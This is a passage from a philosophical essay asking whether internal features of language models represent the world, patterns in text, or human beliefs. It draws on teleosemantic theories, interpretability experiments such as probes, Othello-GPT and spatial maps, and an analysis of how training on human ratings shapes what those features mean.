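Millikan's derived functions allow this answer to explain learning without action. A baby may learn how objects move by watching them, long before it can catch a ball. If prediction errors alone shape the baby's brain, its new visual states have never helped it to do anything. But the baby's learning mechanism exists because the states such mechanisms produced in earlier generations helped people to act. A new state can derive a function from this mechanism before the baby has any use for it.

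Neither the S-model nor a language model has a comparable background if its history consists only of prediction. Engineers designed the training algorithm with purposes in mind, and a model's states may derive worldly functions from those purposes, but then their worldly content would not come from prediction alone.

The answer also implies that connecting a model to a robot isn't enough, because the actions have to influence what training keeps. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this point about SayCan, a system in which a language model turns a request for an apple into steps for a robot to carry out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model's weights, so they give its features no new functions. RT-2, a later system from Google, is more promising because its training includes robot actions. But it learned these actions largely by imitating recorded demonstrations,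 so its training still scored how well its output matched a record. A robot whose weights changed depending on whether it delivered the apple would be much more like the frog.

### What the producer can contribute

So far the argument has mostly concerned consumers. Paul Pietroski's 1992 example of the kimu suggests that the producer should limit how far away a state's content can be. The kimu are simple, colour-blind creatures hunted by predators called snorfs. One kimu is born with a mechanism that detects red and makes it approach red things. Every morning it climbs a hill towards the red sunrise, so it happens to be out of the valley when the snorfs hunt there. It survives, and the mechanism spreads.

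On a purely consumer-based theory, the state that red light produces seems to mean that there are no snorfs in that direction, because their absence made the climb useful. But no kimu could recognise a snorf, even at close range. Pietroski thinks it is much more natural to say the state is about red.

Text is more like the light that a fly reflects than like the sunrise in Pietroski's example, because it usually changes when the facts do. A language model can detect words but not Texas, so if we share Pietroski's reaction to his example, we may conclude that the Texas feature is about words. But red light and safety go together only because of where the snorfs happen to hunt. If the snorfs moved to the hill, the sunrise would look the same. Text about Dallas matches the facts because people find out where Dallas is and tell each other. If Dallas changed states, people would usually start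 to write something different, even if there was a delay.

Nicholas Shea's "Consumers Need Information" (2007) offers a more general reason to put a condition on the producer's side. We often explain an animal's success by saying that it represented its surroundings correctly. If the content is *by definition* the condition for success, this explanation tells us little more than that the animal succeeded because the condition for its success was met. Shea therefore adds that, at least in simple systems, the representation must correlate with that condition. If $R$ is the occurrence of the representation and $C$ is the condition, then

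$$P(C \mid R) > P(C)$$

Suppose that the state in question is Texas in 2% of passages, but in 90% of those that activate the Texas feature. The worldly content and its rivals all pass the test easily, because the feature's activation makes it more probable that the state is Texas, that the writer takes it to be Texas, and that words associated with Texas will follow. We also shouldn't simply choose the condition with the strongest correlation, because that is often the nearest link in a causal chain, and the frog's signal would then tend to be about light.

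The test is more useful for misconceptions. A feature that links Vikings with horns makes it more probable that the writer pictures Viking helmets with horns, but no more probable that real ones had them. Shea's condition therefore favours content about belief over worldly content in this case.

Millikan's later work, by contrast, gives some support to worldly content. Natural information, in her sense, depends on a correlation that holds for a reason in the places where an animal relies on it. She argues that people can pick up such information through language much as they do through perception. Someone who hears a reliable speaker say that it is raining learns about the rain, as they would by hearing it on the roof. On this view, the mechanisms that produce the Texas feature could pick up information about Texas through text, as a frog's eye picks up information about a fly through light.

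In the published version of their paper, however, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state is about the world only if it has a suitable informational connection to the world and a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. Text can supply the connection, as it does between Aristotle and people today. The function is harder to establish, because a model in pre-training only predicts more words, whereas a person who hears about the rain may take an umbrella.

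The producer's sensitivity therefore makes worldly content possible but no more likely than the alternatives. It can rule out a condition that leaves no trace in text, such as a country secretly changing its capital, but it can't distinguish between conditions that all leave the same trace.

### Could a feature have several contents?

The training history may not single out one of these contents either. Bergman (2024) argues in *Living with semantic indeterminacy* that proponents of teleosemantics can accept this result without concluding that the theory has failed. He calls a theory semantically indeterminate if some representation meets its conditions for having more than one content. He calls each of these contents a content candidate, and the full set the representation's indeterminacy profile.

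An indeterminate theory of content can still exclude many contents. Bergman illustrates this with a crude theory on which a thought is about whatever helped to cause it. He thinks his mother is tall, partly because she is 180 cm tall and partly because he is visiting his parents for Christmas, which gave him occasion to think about her height. Both facts are therefore candidates for the thought's content. The fact that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon is not a candidate, because it presumably had no part in causing the thought.

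The Texas feature's profile might have three members: that words associated with Texas tend to follow text like this, that the writer takes the state in question to be Texas, and that the state in question is Texas. The profile would not include the level of oxygen in the air or the history of the state's borders. It might include contents that are hard to express in English. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their blog post that a model could track features of the world that matter for prediction but do not match human concepts.

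Bergman proposes to judge indeterminate theories by the same standards as any other theory of content. A theory should account for the ways in which people actually attribute contents, and it should allow content to do its usual explanatory work. He lists three parts of that work:

- The content should set a standard that the representation can fail to meet. If a fault activated the Texas feature on a sentence about Miami, Florida, the feature would be mistaken on all three candidates.
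- It should make sense of the behaviour that the representation helps to produce. Answering "Austin" makes sense on each candidate.
- The representation should carry information about the condition that its content picks out. The Texas feature correlates with all three conditions.

Another advantage of the view is that it can account for people's conflicting attributions of content. Some say the feature represents Texas, and others say it represents patterns in text. Bergman argues that an indeterminate theory is well placed to justify both. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that philosophers' worries about indeterminacy are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations.

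The drawback is that if a court secretly transferred Dallas to Oklahoma, there would be no fact about whether the feature was really mistaken. This will disappoint anyone who wants to know whether a model can be wrong when everyone else is too.

But indeterminacy need not affect every feature equally. If a feature developed largely from passages that repeated a misconception, it helped prediction by tracking what people believed rather than what was true, which rules out the worldly candidate. Belief and fact rarely differed in the text from which the Texas feature developed. Later training could separate the two candidates if it rewarded the model for answers that were true but unpopular.

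## Experiments on which correspondence the model uses

Geography, belief and wording nearly always agree in the text that shaped the Texas feature. But researchers can change an internal state in a trained model and see how its predictions change, which may indicate what the model relies on. To support worldly content, an experiment would have to show that later computation responds to the state, which is the causal sensitivity that Williams describes. It would also have to show that the model's success depends more on how well the state matches the world than on how well it matches the statistics of text.

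Williams calls the second condition success relevance. A match with the world does not always meet it. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues found that language models' internal states for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. Williams points out that the ways people use words like "turquoise" and "navy" may share this arrangement. If so, the models could be using the match with text, and the match with colours would be a side effect.

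### Harding's three criteria

In 2023 Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned some common philosophical requirements into experimental ones. A pattern of internal activity represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** The activity carries information about the property.
- **Use:** The system uses this information to perform its task.
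- **Misrepresentation:** On a particular input, the activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Researchers test whether a network's internal activity carries information about a property by training a probe, a small separate program that predicts the property from that activity. If the probe predicts well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the activity carries the information, though the network may not use it.

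To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers remove it and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If the model used information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two verbs to about 50% each. If the model instead switched to "was" at 99%, the intervention would have changed something other than grammatical number.

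Harding states the requirement mathematically. Let $h$ be the activity on one input, $a(h)$ the activity after the intervention, and $g_Z(h)$ the probabilities that a probe assigns to the possible values of property $Z$. The intervention has to make the probe less certain, which means raising the entropy $H$ of its guess:

$$H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h))$$

A probe that moves from 95% against 5% to even odds goes from 0.29 bits of entropy to 1 bit. This must hold for every successful probe that plausibly reads the activity as the later layers do. The intervention must also leave the guesses about every other property $Y$ almost unchanged:

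$$D_{KL}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another.

This is hard to do with the Texas feature. Let $Z$ be the state Dallas is actually in and $Y$ the state the writer takes it to be in. An intervention that makes a probe's prediction of one uncertain will probably do the same for the other. Harding accepts that if nobody can separate two properties in this way, it may be indeterminate which of them the activity represents. She also mentions that running the experiment only on inputs where the two properties differ would reduce the problem.

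To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could alter the model's activity until probes classify the word as a noun, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the judgement improves. The same procedure would work if a fault activated a Texas feature on a sentence about Miami. It works less well where fact and belief differ, because researchers would first have to decide which counts as correct.

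Harding also raises a problem for experiments that replace the model's activity on one input with its activity on another, as the California swap did. These experiments rely on the assumptions that the model represented the second input correctly and that the two inputs differ only in the property of interest. But the Dallas and Oakland sentences differ both in the state involved and in the words that tend to appear near the city's name.

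Harding stipulates the system's task and what counts as a good output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes every claim about representation relative to a task, and so less general. The paper also drops the misrepresentation criterion. A follower of Millikan would keep that criterion but would not let the experimenter choose the task, because a mechanism's function comes from its history.

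### Williams's two-way test

Williams proposes an experiment to compare the two correspondences. Researchers would adjust the internal states at some layer to match the actual relations between countries and capitals more closely and, separately, to match the relations between their names in text more closely. The model relies on whichever correspondence improves its performance more when tightened, or harms it more when loosened.

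The test needs cases in which the two correspondences differ. Williams suggests that "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". He adds that for a model with only pre-training, performing better has to mean giving likely text a higher probability, even when that text is false.

This measure may seem to guarantee a win for text, but it doesn't. Suppose that half of the relevant passages come from encyclopedias, which name Canberra as the capital, and half from quiz contestants who wrongly say "Sydney". A model might have one state for the capital and another for the speaker's reliability, with later layers that replace the capital by the largest city when the speaker is unreliable. If it gives the actual token a probability of 0.9 in both kinds of passage, its average loss is 0.11. Now suppose that researchers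 push the first state towards Sydney, and the probability of "Canberra" in the encyclopedias falls to 0.2. The contestants' passages stay at 0.9, because Sydney is still the largest city. The average loss rises to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.9) \approx 0.86$$

So a state that matches the facts can be better for predicting a mixture of true and false statements.

Even this result would rule out only the kind of textual content that the researchers had tested, which is crude co-occurrence. "Sydney" may appear with "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, but most writers complete "the capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". A state that tracked this more specific pattern would also pass the test, as would one that tracked informed opinion, so passing can't show that the state tracks the facts.

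### Maps inside existing models

Much of the interest in worldly content comes from experiments with maps. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of almost 40,000 places through existing models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. For each model, they trained a linear probe to calculate latitude and longitude from the activity at the last token of the name. (Williams describes them as training the models, but they trained only the probes.) For the largest model, Llama-2-70b, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it had not seen. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, the figure was 36%.

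Gurnee and Tegmark raise a less exciting explanation of their own result. A model might have separate features for being in countries such as France and Japan, with no information about where these countries are. The probe could then learn to map each country's feature to the coordinates of that country's centre. This would put most cities roughly in the right place, but the geometry would come from the probe's training rather than the model.

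Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured how often the predicted positions of other places fell closer to its true location than its own predicted position did. This would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate rose from 7% to 16% when the probe had seen nothing from the place's country. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has a geometry of its own.

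But text also contains spatial information. Earlier researchers had recovered rough relative positions of cities from co-occurrence statistics, though only for a few hundred well-known cities and with fairly weak correlations. Gurnee and Tegmark also cite a study by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh on the geography of Middle-earth in *The Lord of the Rings*. If the text of a novel encodes a map of a fictional place, a probe could find such a map in a model even though it matches no real place.

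A probe's success also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this on a single neuron in Llama-2-7b whose activity correlated with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed the neuron at different values, the model's prediction of the decade changed. This is evidence that the prediction depends causally on the neuron, but the neuron could be tracking either the actual release date or the date people usually give.

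### Moving cities towards and away from their coordinates

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came closer to a test of success relevance. They gave GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, prompts that named a city and continued "is located in the country of". At the twelfth layer they altered the state at the city's last token. A probe's error, $L$, indicated how far the state was from the city's true coordinates, and they repeatedly changed the state $h$ to reduce that error:

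$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}$$

In another condition they reversed the sign, which pushed the state away from the true coordinates. After 80 steps the results were as follows:

| Measure | Towards the true coordinates | Away from them |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Rose by 0.0018 | Fell to nearly zero |
| True country among the top five answers | Rose by 0.0035 | Fell to nearly zero |
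| Average change in the true country's logit | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

If the other logits stay the same, lowering a token's logit by 9.25 divides its odds by about 10,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gains were tiny because the model was already performing close to its best.

The large losses are hard to interpret because eighty steps in the wrong direction may move a state far from anything the model normally produces and destroy much more than information about location. Harding observes that this kind of method does nothing to prevent changes to other properties, and proposes adding a penalty for changes in other probes' outputs. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues found that random changes did not affect how well a separate classifier identified a city's country. So not every disturbance is harmful, but the harmful ones might still have removed the link between a city's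 name and a country's name.

A more specific intervention had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues pushed the state for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. This raised the classifier's scores for South American countries and lowered them for Asian ones, but not by enough to change the final answer.

Williams criticizes Chen and colleagues for scoring GPT-Neo's answers against geography, since the model had only pre-training and its success should therefore depend on likely text. Williams also objects that they adjusted only the match with real locations and did not compare it with a match to co-occurrence statistics. Scoring against text might have produced much the same numbers, since "Japan" is both the true and the likely answer for Tokyo. Because the true and likely answers agree, the experiment cannot show which correspondence the model uses.

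The dataset contains some more useful cases. Chen and colleagues added the region to distinguish cities with the same name, as in "London, Ontario". "London" alone is presumably associated with "United Kingdom", but the correct answer here is "Canada". Comparing only such names would come closer to the two-way test, although writers know that London, Ontario is in Canada, so belief and fact would still agree.

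Chen and colleagues offer another argument for a real map. In one of their models, interventions worked better when the probe measured distance around the globe rather than just differences in latitude and longitude. They conclude that the model captures some of the earth's true geometry, beyond statistical correlation. But text probably reflects distance around the globe too. The longitudes of Fiji and Samoa are numerically far apart because the islands lie on opposite sides of the 180th meridian, yet people write about them as neighbours.

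Newer work has strengthened the evidence that models use spatial information. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers altered a model's state along a direction for "above" and got the intended answer in all 100 cases. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that removing the most important spatial features reduced accuracy by 29% on orientation tasks and 14.5% on spatial instruction-following tasks, while removing unrelated features had a negligible effect. That comparison is good evidence against general damage as the explanation for the drop. However, a model's use of spatial information is compatible with either kind of content.

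### One vector for many capitals

The experiment on capitals that Williams describes has a similar limit. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) worked mainly with GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers. They applied the prediction head after each layer to see which token ranked highest, and found that the vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" took effect at layer 19.

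They then inserted this vector into prompts that had nothing to do with capitals. One prompt repeated "table mug free China", so only the vector could have led the model to favour "Beijing". Across the countries they tested, the correct capital rose on average from about tenth place to third, and it came first in 21.3% of cases. Insertion had no real effect in about 37% of cases for countries and about 20% for US states.

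Merullo and colleagues suspect that the failures reflect weak associations between some capitals and countries that the training text rarely mentions. The mechanism's dependence on how often names occur together doesn't by itself favour textual content, because people also know less about countries they have seldom read about. Someone who can't name the capital of Armenia may still have a belief about Paris that is about the city and not the word.

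The study's other tasks are more of a problem for worldly content. A similar vector capitalised the first letter of words, ranking the right token first in 53.5% of cases, and another changed verbs to the past tense, succeeding in 7.8%. Nothing outside language makes "Brown" the capitalised form of "brown". A vector that turns one item into another across many contexts can therefore serve a purely textual task, so finding one for capital cities does not establish that it represents a political relation between cities and countries.

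Testing the vector on "Australia" would help. If it reliably produced "Canberra", the mechanism would depend on something more specific than which city name appears most often with the country. That could be the pattern of words in statements about capitals, as in the two-way test.

### The board in Othello-GPT

Board games allow much cleaner interventions. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Each token named the square where a player had placed a disc, and the network received no information about the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization could not explain this, because a network trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still made errors only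 0.02% of the time when tested on games with all four openings.

Probes could recover the contents of each square from the network's activity. To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed the activity so that the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if they had not changed.

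The method also worked on boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. This is strong evidence that later layers respond to the individual squares. No record in the training data leads to such a board, so the result also counts against a simple statistical reading, on which the activity represents only which moves tend to follow a record like the current one.

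*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler description of the same network. A linear probe that classified discs as black or white was only about 75% accurate, but one that classified them as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, was over 99% accurate. Adding a single vector per layer could change which player the model represented as owning a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors. This finding fits a consumer-based theory well, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, whatever their colour. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that the board layout also emerged in seven other language models.

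The board representation does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. A larger share of the empty squares become legal moves as the board fills up, so the network may use a shortcut. Yet changing the represented board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average. Several mechanisms can contribute to one prediction, as with the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

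None of this can distinguish content about the text from content about the world, because the record of moves fixes the position. Suppose a player opens at C5 but a clerk writes D6. The players still look at the real board, so some later moves in the record will be illegal on the board that the record implies. If a training set contained many such errors, a network could improve its predictions by tracking where the discs really were. Its state could then match either the recorded board or the real one, and researchers could compare the effects of making each match closer. The state might still represent the players' beliefs about the board rather than the board itself, because the players choose their moves according to where they see the discs.

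Another artificial task shows that a model's states need not follow the layout of its world. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) examined models that process walks between the nodes of small grids. In one analysis, the states for the nodes clustered by the moves possible from each node, not by its position. If a move is a step up, down, left or right, a four-by-four grid has sixteen positions but only nine sets of possible moves, because some nodes, such as the four in the middle, allow the same moves. Those nine sets may be enough to predict the next step of a random walk. The study also found separate directions for horizontal and vertical position, so the same general kind of training can produce states organized by possible moves or by position.

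### When truth and likely text differ

Natural language offers several ways to separate what is true from what a text is likely to say, but each has its own difficulty:

| Passage | True answer | Likely answer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contestant who thinks that Sydney is Australia's capital is about to answer | Canberra | Sydney | A state for Canberra may track informed opinion |
| A novel says that Australia has moved its capital to Perth | Canberra | Perth | The model may copy "Perth" from the prompt |
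| After training, Australia really moves its capital to Perth, but writers have not noticed | Perth | Canberra | The model's state would be the same whatever its content |

The contestant case is the most informative of these. If a state for Canberra remained active while the model predicted "Sydney", and changing that state altered predictions about other speakers, then some step would track more than the next token. The novel case is less useful. Merullo and colleagues also found that when the prompt already contained the answer, the model could retrieve it with little help from the components that normally recall capitals. A fictional capital might therefore bypass the mechanism whose content is in dispute.

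The last case is the familiar Warsaw and Kraków example. A model cannot respond to a change that has not affected its weights or its prompt, so its failure to respond is not evidence that its features represent text.

Researchers have also looked for representations of truth inside models. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2022 study by Burns and colleagues that found linear structure related to whether a statement is factual. A direction that separates true statements from false ones may also separate widely accepted statements from rejected ones, or familiar wording from strange wording. A convincing test would need false statements that sound familiar and true ones that sound odd. To distinguish truth from informed opinion, it would also need statements that experts had got wrong.

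Text can contain evidence about facts that none of its writers believed. Until the 1980s, doctors blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and acid, although a bacterium causes many of them. Suppose a model trained only on medical notes from before the 1980s, some of which recorded ulcers healing after patients took antibiotics for unrelated infections. A state that matched the presence of the bacterium could help the model predict these recoveries, but one that matched the doctors' opinions could not. Content about human belief would therefore explain this state much less well than it explains the Texas feature, though a defender of textual content might still say that the state tracks a pattern among words like "antibiotics" and "healed".

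### Present use and past selection

All these interventions show what a finished model uses now. On Millikan's theory, content depends on what explained the success of the model's mechanisms while training was shaping them. Present use is some evidence of this, since a mechanism that now improves predictions by matching a certain condition probably did so during training too. But the imagined twin networks, one trained on an English corpus and the other on an identical but meaningless corpus, have the same weights, so no experiment on the finished networks could reveal a difference in content that came from their histories.

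Researchers can study part of the training history directly by examining copies of a model saved at different points. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest doing this to see whether separate features for places turn into a coherent map at a particular stage. Running the two-way test on each copy would show whether a match with the facts already improved predictions while the relevant mechanism was forming.

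Artificial text would give experimenters more control. Li and colleagues propose generating sentences from a simulated world, as a step between Othello and natural language. The simulation could include reporters who sometimes hold false beliefs and sometimes write things they don't believe. Experimenters would know the facts and beliefs behind every passage, as well as its wording. They could then calculate from the gradients which passages had strengthened a feature, and check whether the feature matched the facts, the beliefs or only the words in those passages.

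## What training on human ratings changes

Pre-training keeps a mechanism if it helps predict existing text. People who rate a model's answers can reject an answer because it is false, even if it is a likely continuation of the prompt. The best-known way to train a model on such ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### What success depends on at each step

When developers train a model on sample conversations, success still means matching tokens that someone has already supplied. RLHF, which usually comes next, has four steps:

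1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. It composes these answers itself, so there is no existing text for them to match.
2. People compare the answers in pairs. Which answer wins depends on what the rater takes it to mean and what the rater believes about the subject, and probably also on its tone and length.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers. It succeeds if its scores predict which answers the raters preferred.
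4. The training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Success now depends on the reward model, which, as Williams puts it, acts as a proxy for the raters.

In the usual version of step 3, the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

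If nine raters in ten prefer A, the difference should be $\ln 9$, or about 2.20. Step 4 then maximises the average value of

$$r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities that the original and the adjusted model give to answer $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible result makes $\pi(y)$ proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Neither formula has a term for the facts, which can affect training only by affecting what the raters choose.

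A newer method, direct preference optimization, uses no reward model. It raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, so success depends directly on the raters' comparisons.

### Accuracy as an ultimate function

According to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), models learn to predict tokens throughout training, and human feedback only helps determine which completion counts as correct. This is a fair description of training on sample answers, but it fits RLHF less well, because step 4 does not compare the model's answer with a correct text, and an answer the model gives a high probability can get a low score.

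Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish two kinds of function a language model can have. Its proximate function is to predict the next token. An ultimate function is something broader that the model achieves by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. They argue that training on ratings selects internal states that make accurate answers more probable. These states persist because they carry information about the world, so they acquire the function of carrying it. If training keeps the Texas feature because it helps the model name the right capital, the feature is about Texas rather than text.

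Millikan uses "proximate" differently from Coelho Mollo and Millière. She looks for the most proximate explanation of a consumer's success, which could include what they call an ultimate function. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that training is a form of selection, and holds that the consequences of the predictions a feature leads to are what test it. RLHF adds a person's approval or disapproval to those consequences.

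Williams emphasises that this approval depends on meaning. RLHF can select against an answer *because* it is false or incoherent. A rater who knows some geography will approve of both "Austin is the capital of Texas" and "The Texan capital is Austin", but will reject "Austin is not the capital of Texas". A list of approved strings would not explain this pattern. Williams concludes that a model trained with RLHF can have a different overall task from one that has only been pre-trained. His two-way test should therefore score the RLHF model by whether its answers are true, not by how probable they are.

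This is a good argument that the mechanisms RLHF has shaped represent more than text. It is a weaker argument that they represent the world, because raters can only compare what an answer means with their own beliefs.

### The world or the raters' beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues instead that fine-tuning redirects representation towards the beliefs people express in text and in their annotations of the model's outputs. It also argues that a system can be competent in worldly matters, and even understand them, without having states about the world. If so, a model could be a reliable source on Texas even if its features were only about what people believe about Texas.

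Cojocariu objects that a model's connection to the world depends on that of its raters. A frog that snaps at the wrong thing goes hungry itself. In RLHF, the rater has interacted with the world, but the model receives only a number expressing a judgement of a piece of text. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their use of words like "outside" changes as they get used to living beside a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. Cojocariu thinks the model's associations would begin to shift only when the settlers' own writing entered the training text.

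Ratings could correct the model sooner, because the settlers would reject this advice as soon as they read it. RLHF can therefore make a model respond to a change that nobody has written about yet, if the raters know about it.

A signal can be about the world even if the reward for it comes from someone else. A handler can teach a dog to find explosives by giving it a treat whenever it sits beside the right suitcase. The dog has no use for explosives, and the treat depends on what the handler knows, but the dog's signal is still about explosives. Clever Hans, a horse famous in Berlin in the early 1900s, learned in a similar way to tap out the answers to sums, but he was responding to slight movements that people made when he reached the number they expected. He usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer.

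Both trainers meant to reward correct responses, but the dog could smell explosives, while the horse could only detect what people expected. Content therefore depends partly on what the producer is sensitive to, as Millikan's later work requires. That sensitivity alone does not determine what a language model's features represent, because text carries information about both the facts and what people believe.

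### When the raters share a false belief

Clever Hans failed when his questioners did not know the answer. For a language model, the comparable test is a question that the raters get wrong. Many people wrongly believe that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. Suppose a model has a feature that is active for things visible from the Moon, such as the Pacific Ocean, and weakly active for the Great Wall. When someone asks whether the Wall is visible from the Moon, the model says "Yes" 40% of the time and "No" 60%.

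Now suppose that nine raters in ten prefer "Yes". With $\beta = 1$, the best result for training is to multiply the odds of "Yes" by nine, from 2:3 to 6:1. The probability of "Yes" rises to about 86%, so the ratings have taken a model that was usually right and made it usually wrong. Suppose that training did this by strengthening the feature's response to the Great Wall. The feature's new response is correct on some views and mistaken on others:

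| View | What the feature says is so | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Textual content | "Yes" is the kind of answer that does well after text like this | Correct |
| Content about human belief | People hold that the Wall is visible from the Moon | Correct |
| Worldly content | The Wall is visible from the Moon | Mistaken |
| No determinate content | Nothing settles which of the above | No fact of the matter |

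The visibility of the Wall cannot explain why "Yes" earned a reward, since the Wall is not visible. This is a problem for the worldly verdict, even though that verdict fits our natural judgment that the model has got something wrong. A defender of worldly content could reply that raters also approved of what the model said about the Pacific, which is visible, and that perhaps only the feature's successes of that kind were Normal. Alternatively, RLHF might give the mechanism that produces such features a general function of supporting true answers. The response to the Wall could then have a derived function and still be false, like the belief that persimmons cure mumps.

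Either reply needs a reason to treat the rewards for the Great Wall as exceptions. Raters approved of both answers because they believed them, so their beliefs explain all the rewards, while the facts explain only most of them. The case therefore favours content about human belief, much as the horned Viking helmets did for pre-training. A company may tell its raters to reward only true answers, but training uses only the choices they make.

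The belief view still has to specify *whose* beliefs count. If the raters were astronomers, they would reward "No", although many writers say "Yes". Both groups would then have shaped the feature, and it would be unclear which of them "people" refers to in "people hold that the Wall is visible".

It is more plausible that features represent facts about the world when raters check the answers. Someone who bakes a cake before rating the recipe may change their mind if the cake fails to rise. Whether the recipe works still affects the reward through what the rater believes, but checking makes false beliefs less likely, so fewer rewards can be explained only by a false belief.

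Some training doesn't use a rater's judgement. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with a stored one, but if the person who supplied the stored answer got it wrong, training rewards the error just as mistaken raters would. In programming, a computer can run the model's code and test whether it works. The reward then depends on what the code does, even if everyone expected something else, so content about human belief explains this success poorly. However, the code, the tests and the rules of the programming language normally determine the result, much as a list of moves determines an Othello position. Such rewards therefore support content about how programs behave, and perhaps about numbers, but not about cities or walls.

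### Tasks set in the prompt

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that a prompt can set a worldly task. They cite an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 some colour terms paired with RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen. GPT-3 then did well at giving codes for other colours. In a related experiment, a model saw how a few spatial terms applied to positions in small grids and could then apply related terms, even after the researchers rotated the grids. Success at these tasks seems to depend on colours and positions. Some chatbots also receive hidden instructions to be truthful, which might set a similar standard.

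Cojocariu replies that learning from a prompt is even more clearly confined to language than the other kinds of training. A prompt's examples also cannot select a mechanism, because the weights stay fixed.

Derived functions offer a better account. Training kept the mechanisms that pick up a task from a prompt because they did well on earlier prompts. When they form a new state for a new task, that state can inherit a function from them, as the chameleon's skin pattern does, but it then also inherits their standard of success. If pre-training alone produced the mechanisms, their function is to continue the text well, and a request for truth only indicates which continuation is likely. If raters rewarded accurate answers to such requests, the new state might have content about the world, to whatever extent ratings can provide it. Either way, the prompt adds no connection to the world that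 earlier training lacked.

### Is the procedure too marginal?

Grindrod finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" could make the difference between having content and lacking it. Language models' impressive performance leads us to ask whether they mean anything, and Grindrod attributes that performance to pre-training. GPT-3, for example, outperformed earlier models on a range of tasks, even when those models had been fine-tuned and it had not.

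Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how well a system performs is a separate question from whether its states have content. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a complicated system might produce impressive outputs without any. Training on ratings could therefore introduce a new standard of correctness even if it adds little to a model's abilities. Millikan's theory supports this reply, because it allows a mechanism to get its function from rare successes, as the eyeblink reflex does.

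Grindrod's factual premise has also become dated. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in their 2026 post that fine-tuning has become more and more central to what models can do. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. In July 2025, xAI said that it had run reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training.

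Post-training is therefore no longer marginal, but its larger role does little to settle what the Texas feature represents. DeepSeek's gain came from training on automatically checked problems, such as equations, which a model can usually solve without tracking which state a city is in. Post-training bears on what this feature represents only if some part of it kept the feature *because* the feature led to accurate answers about places.

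### Features that later training merely keeps

The Texas feature probably formed in pre-training, since it helps predict ordinary text. Whether ratings then gave it a new function depends partly on how they acted on it. If we ignore the penalty for changing the model's behaviour, the effect of the feature's strength $a$ on the average reward $\bar{R}$ is

$$\frac{\partial \bar{R}}{\partial a} = \sum_v p_v\,(R_v - \bar{R})\,u_v$$

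where $R_v$ is the reward for answer $v$, and $p_v$ and $u_v$ are its probability and the feature's effect on its logit, as before. Training strengthens the feature when this sum is positive, which happens when the feature tends to favour answers with above-average rewards.

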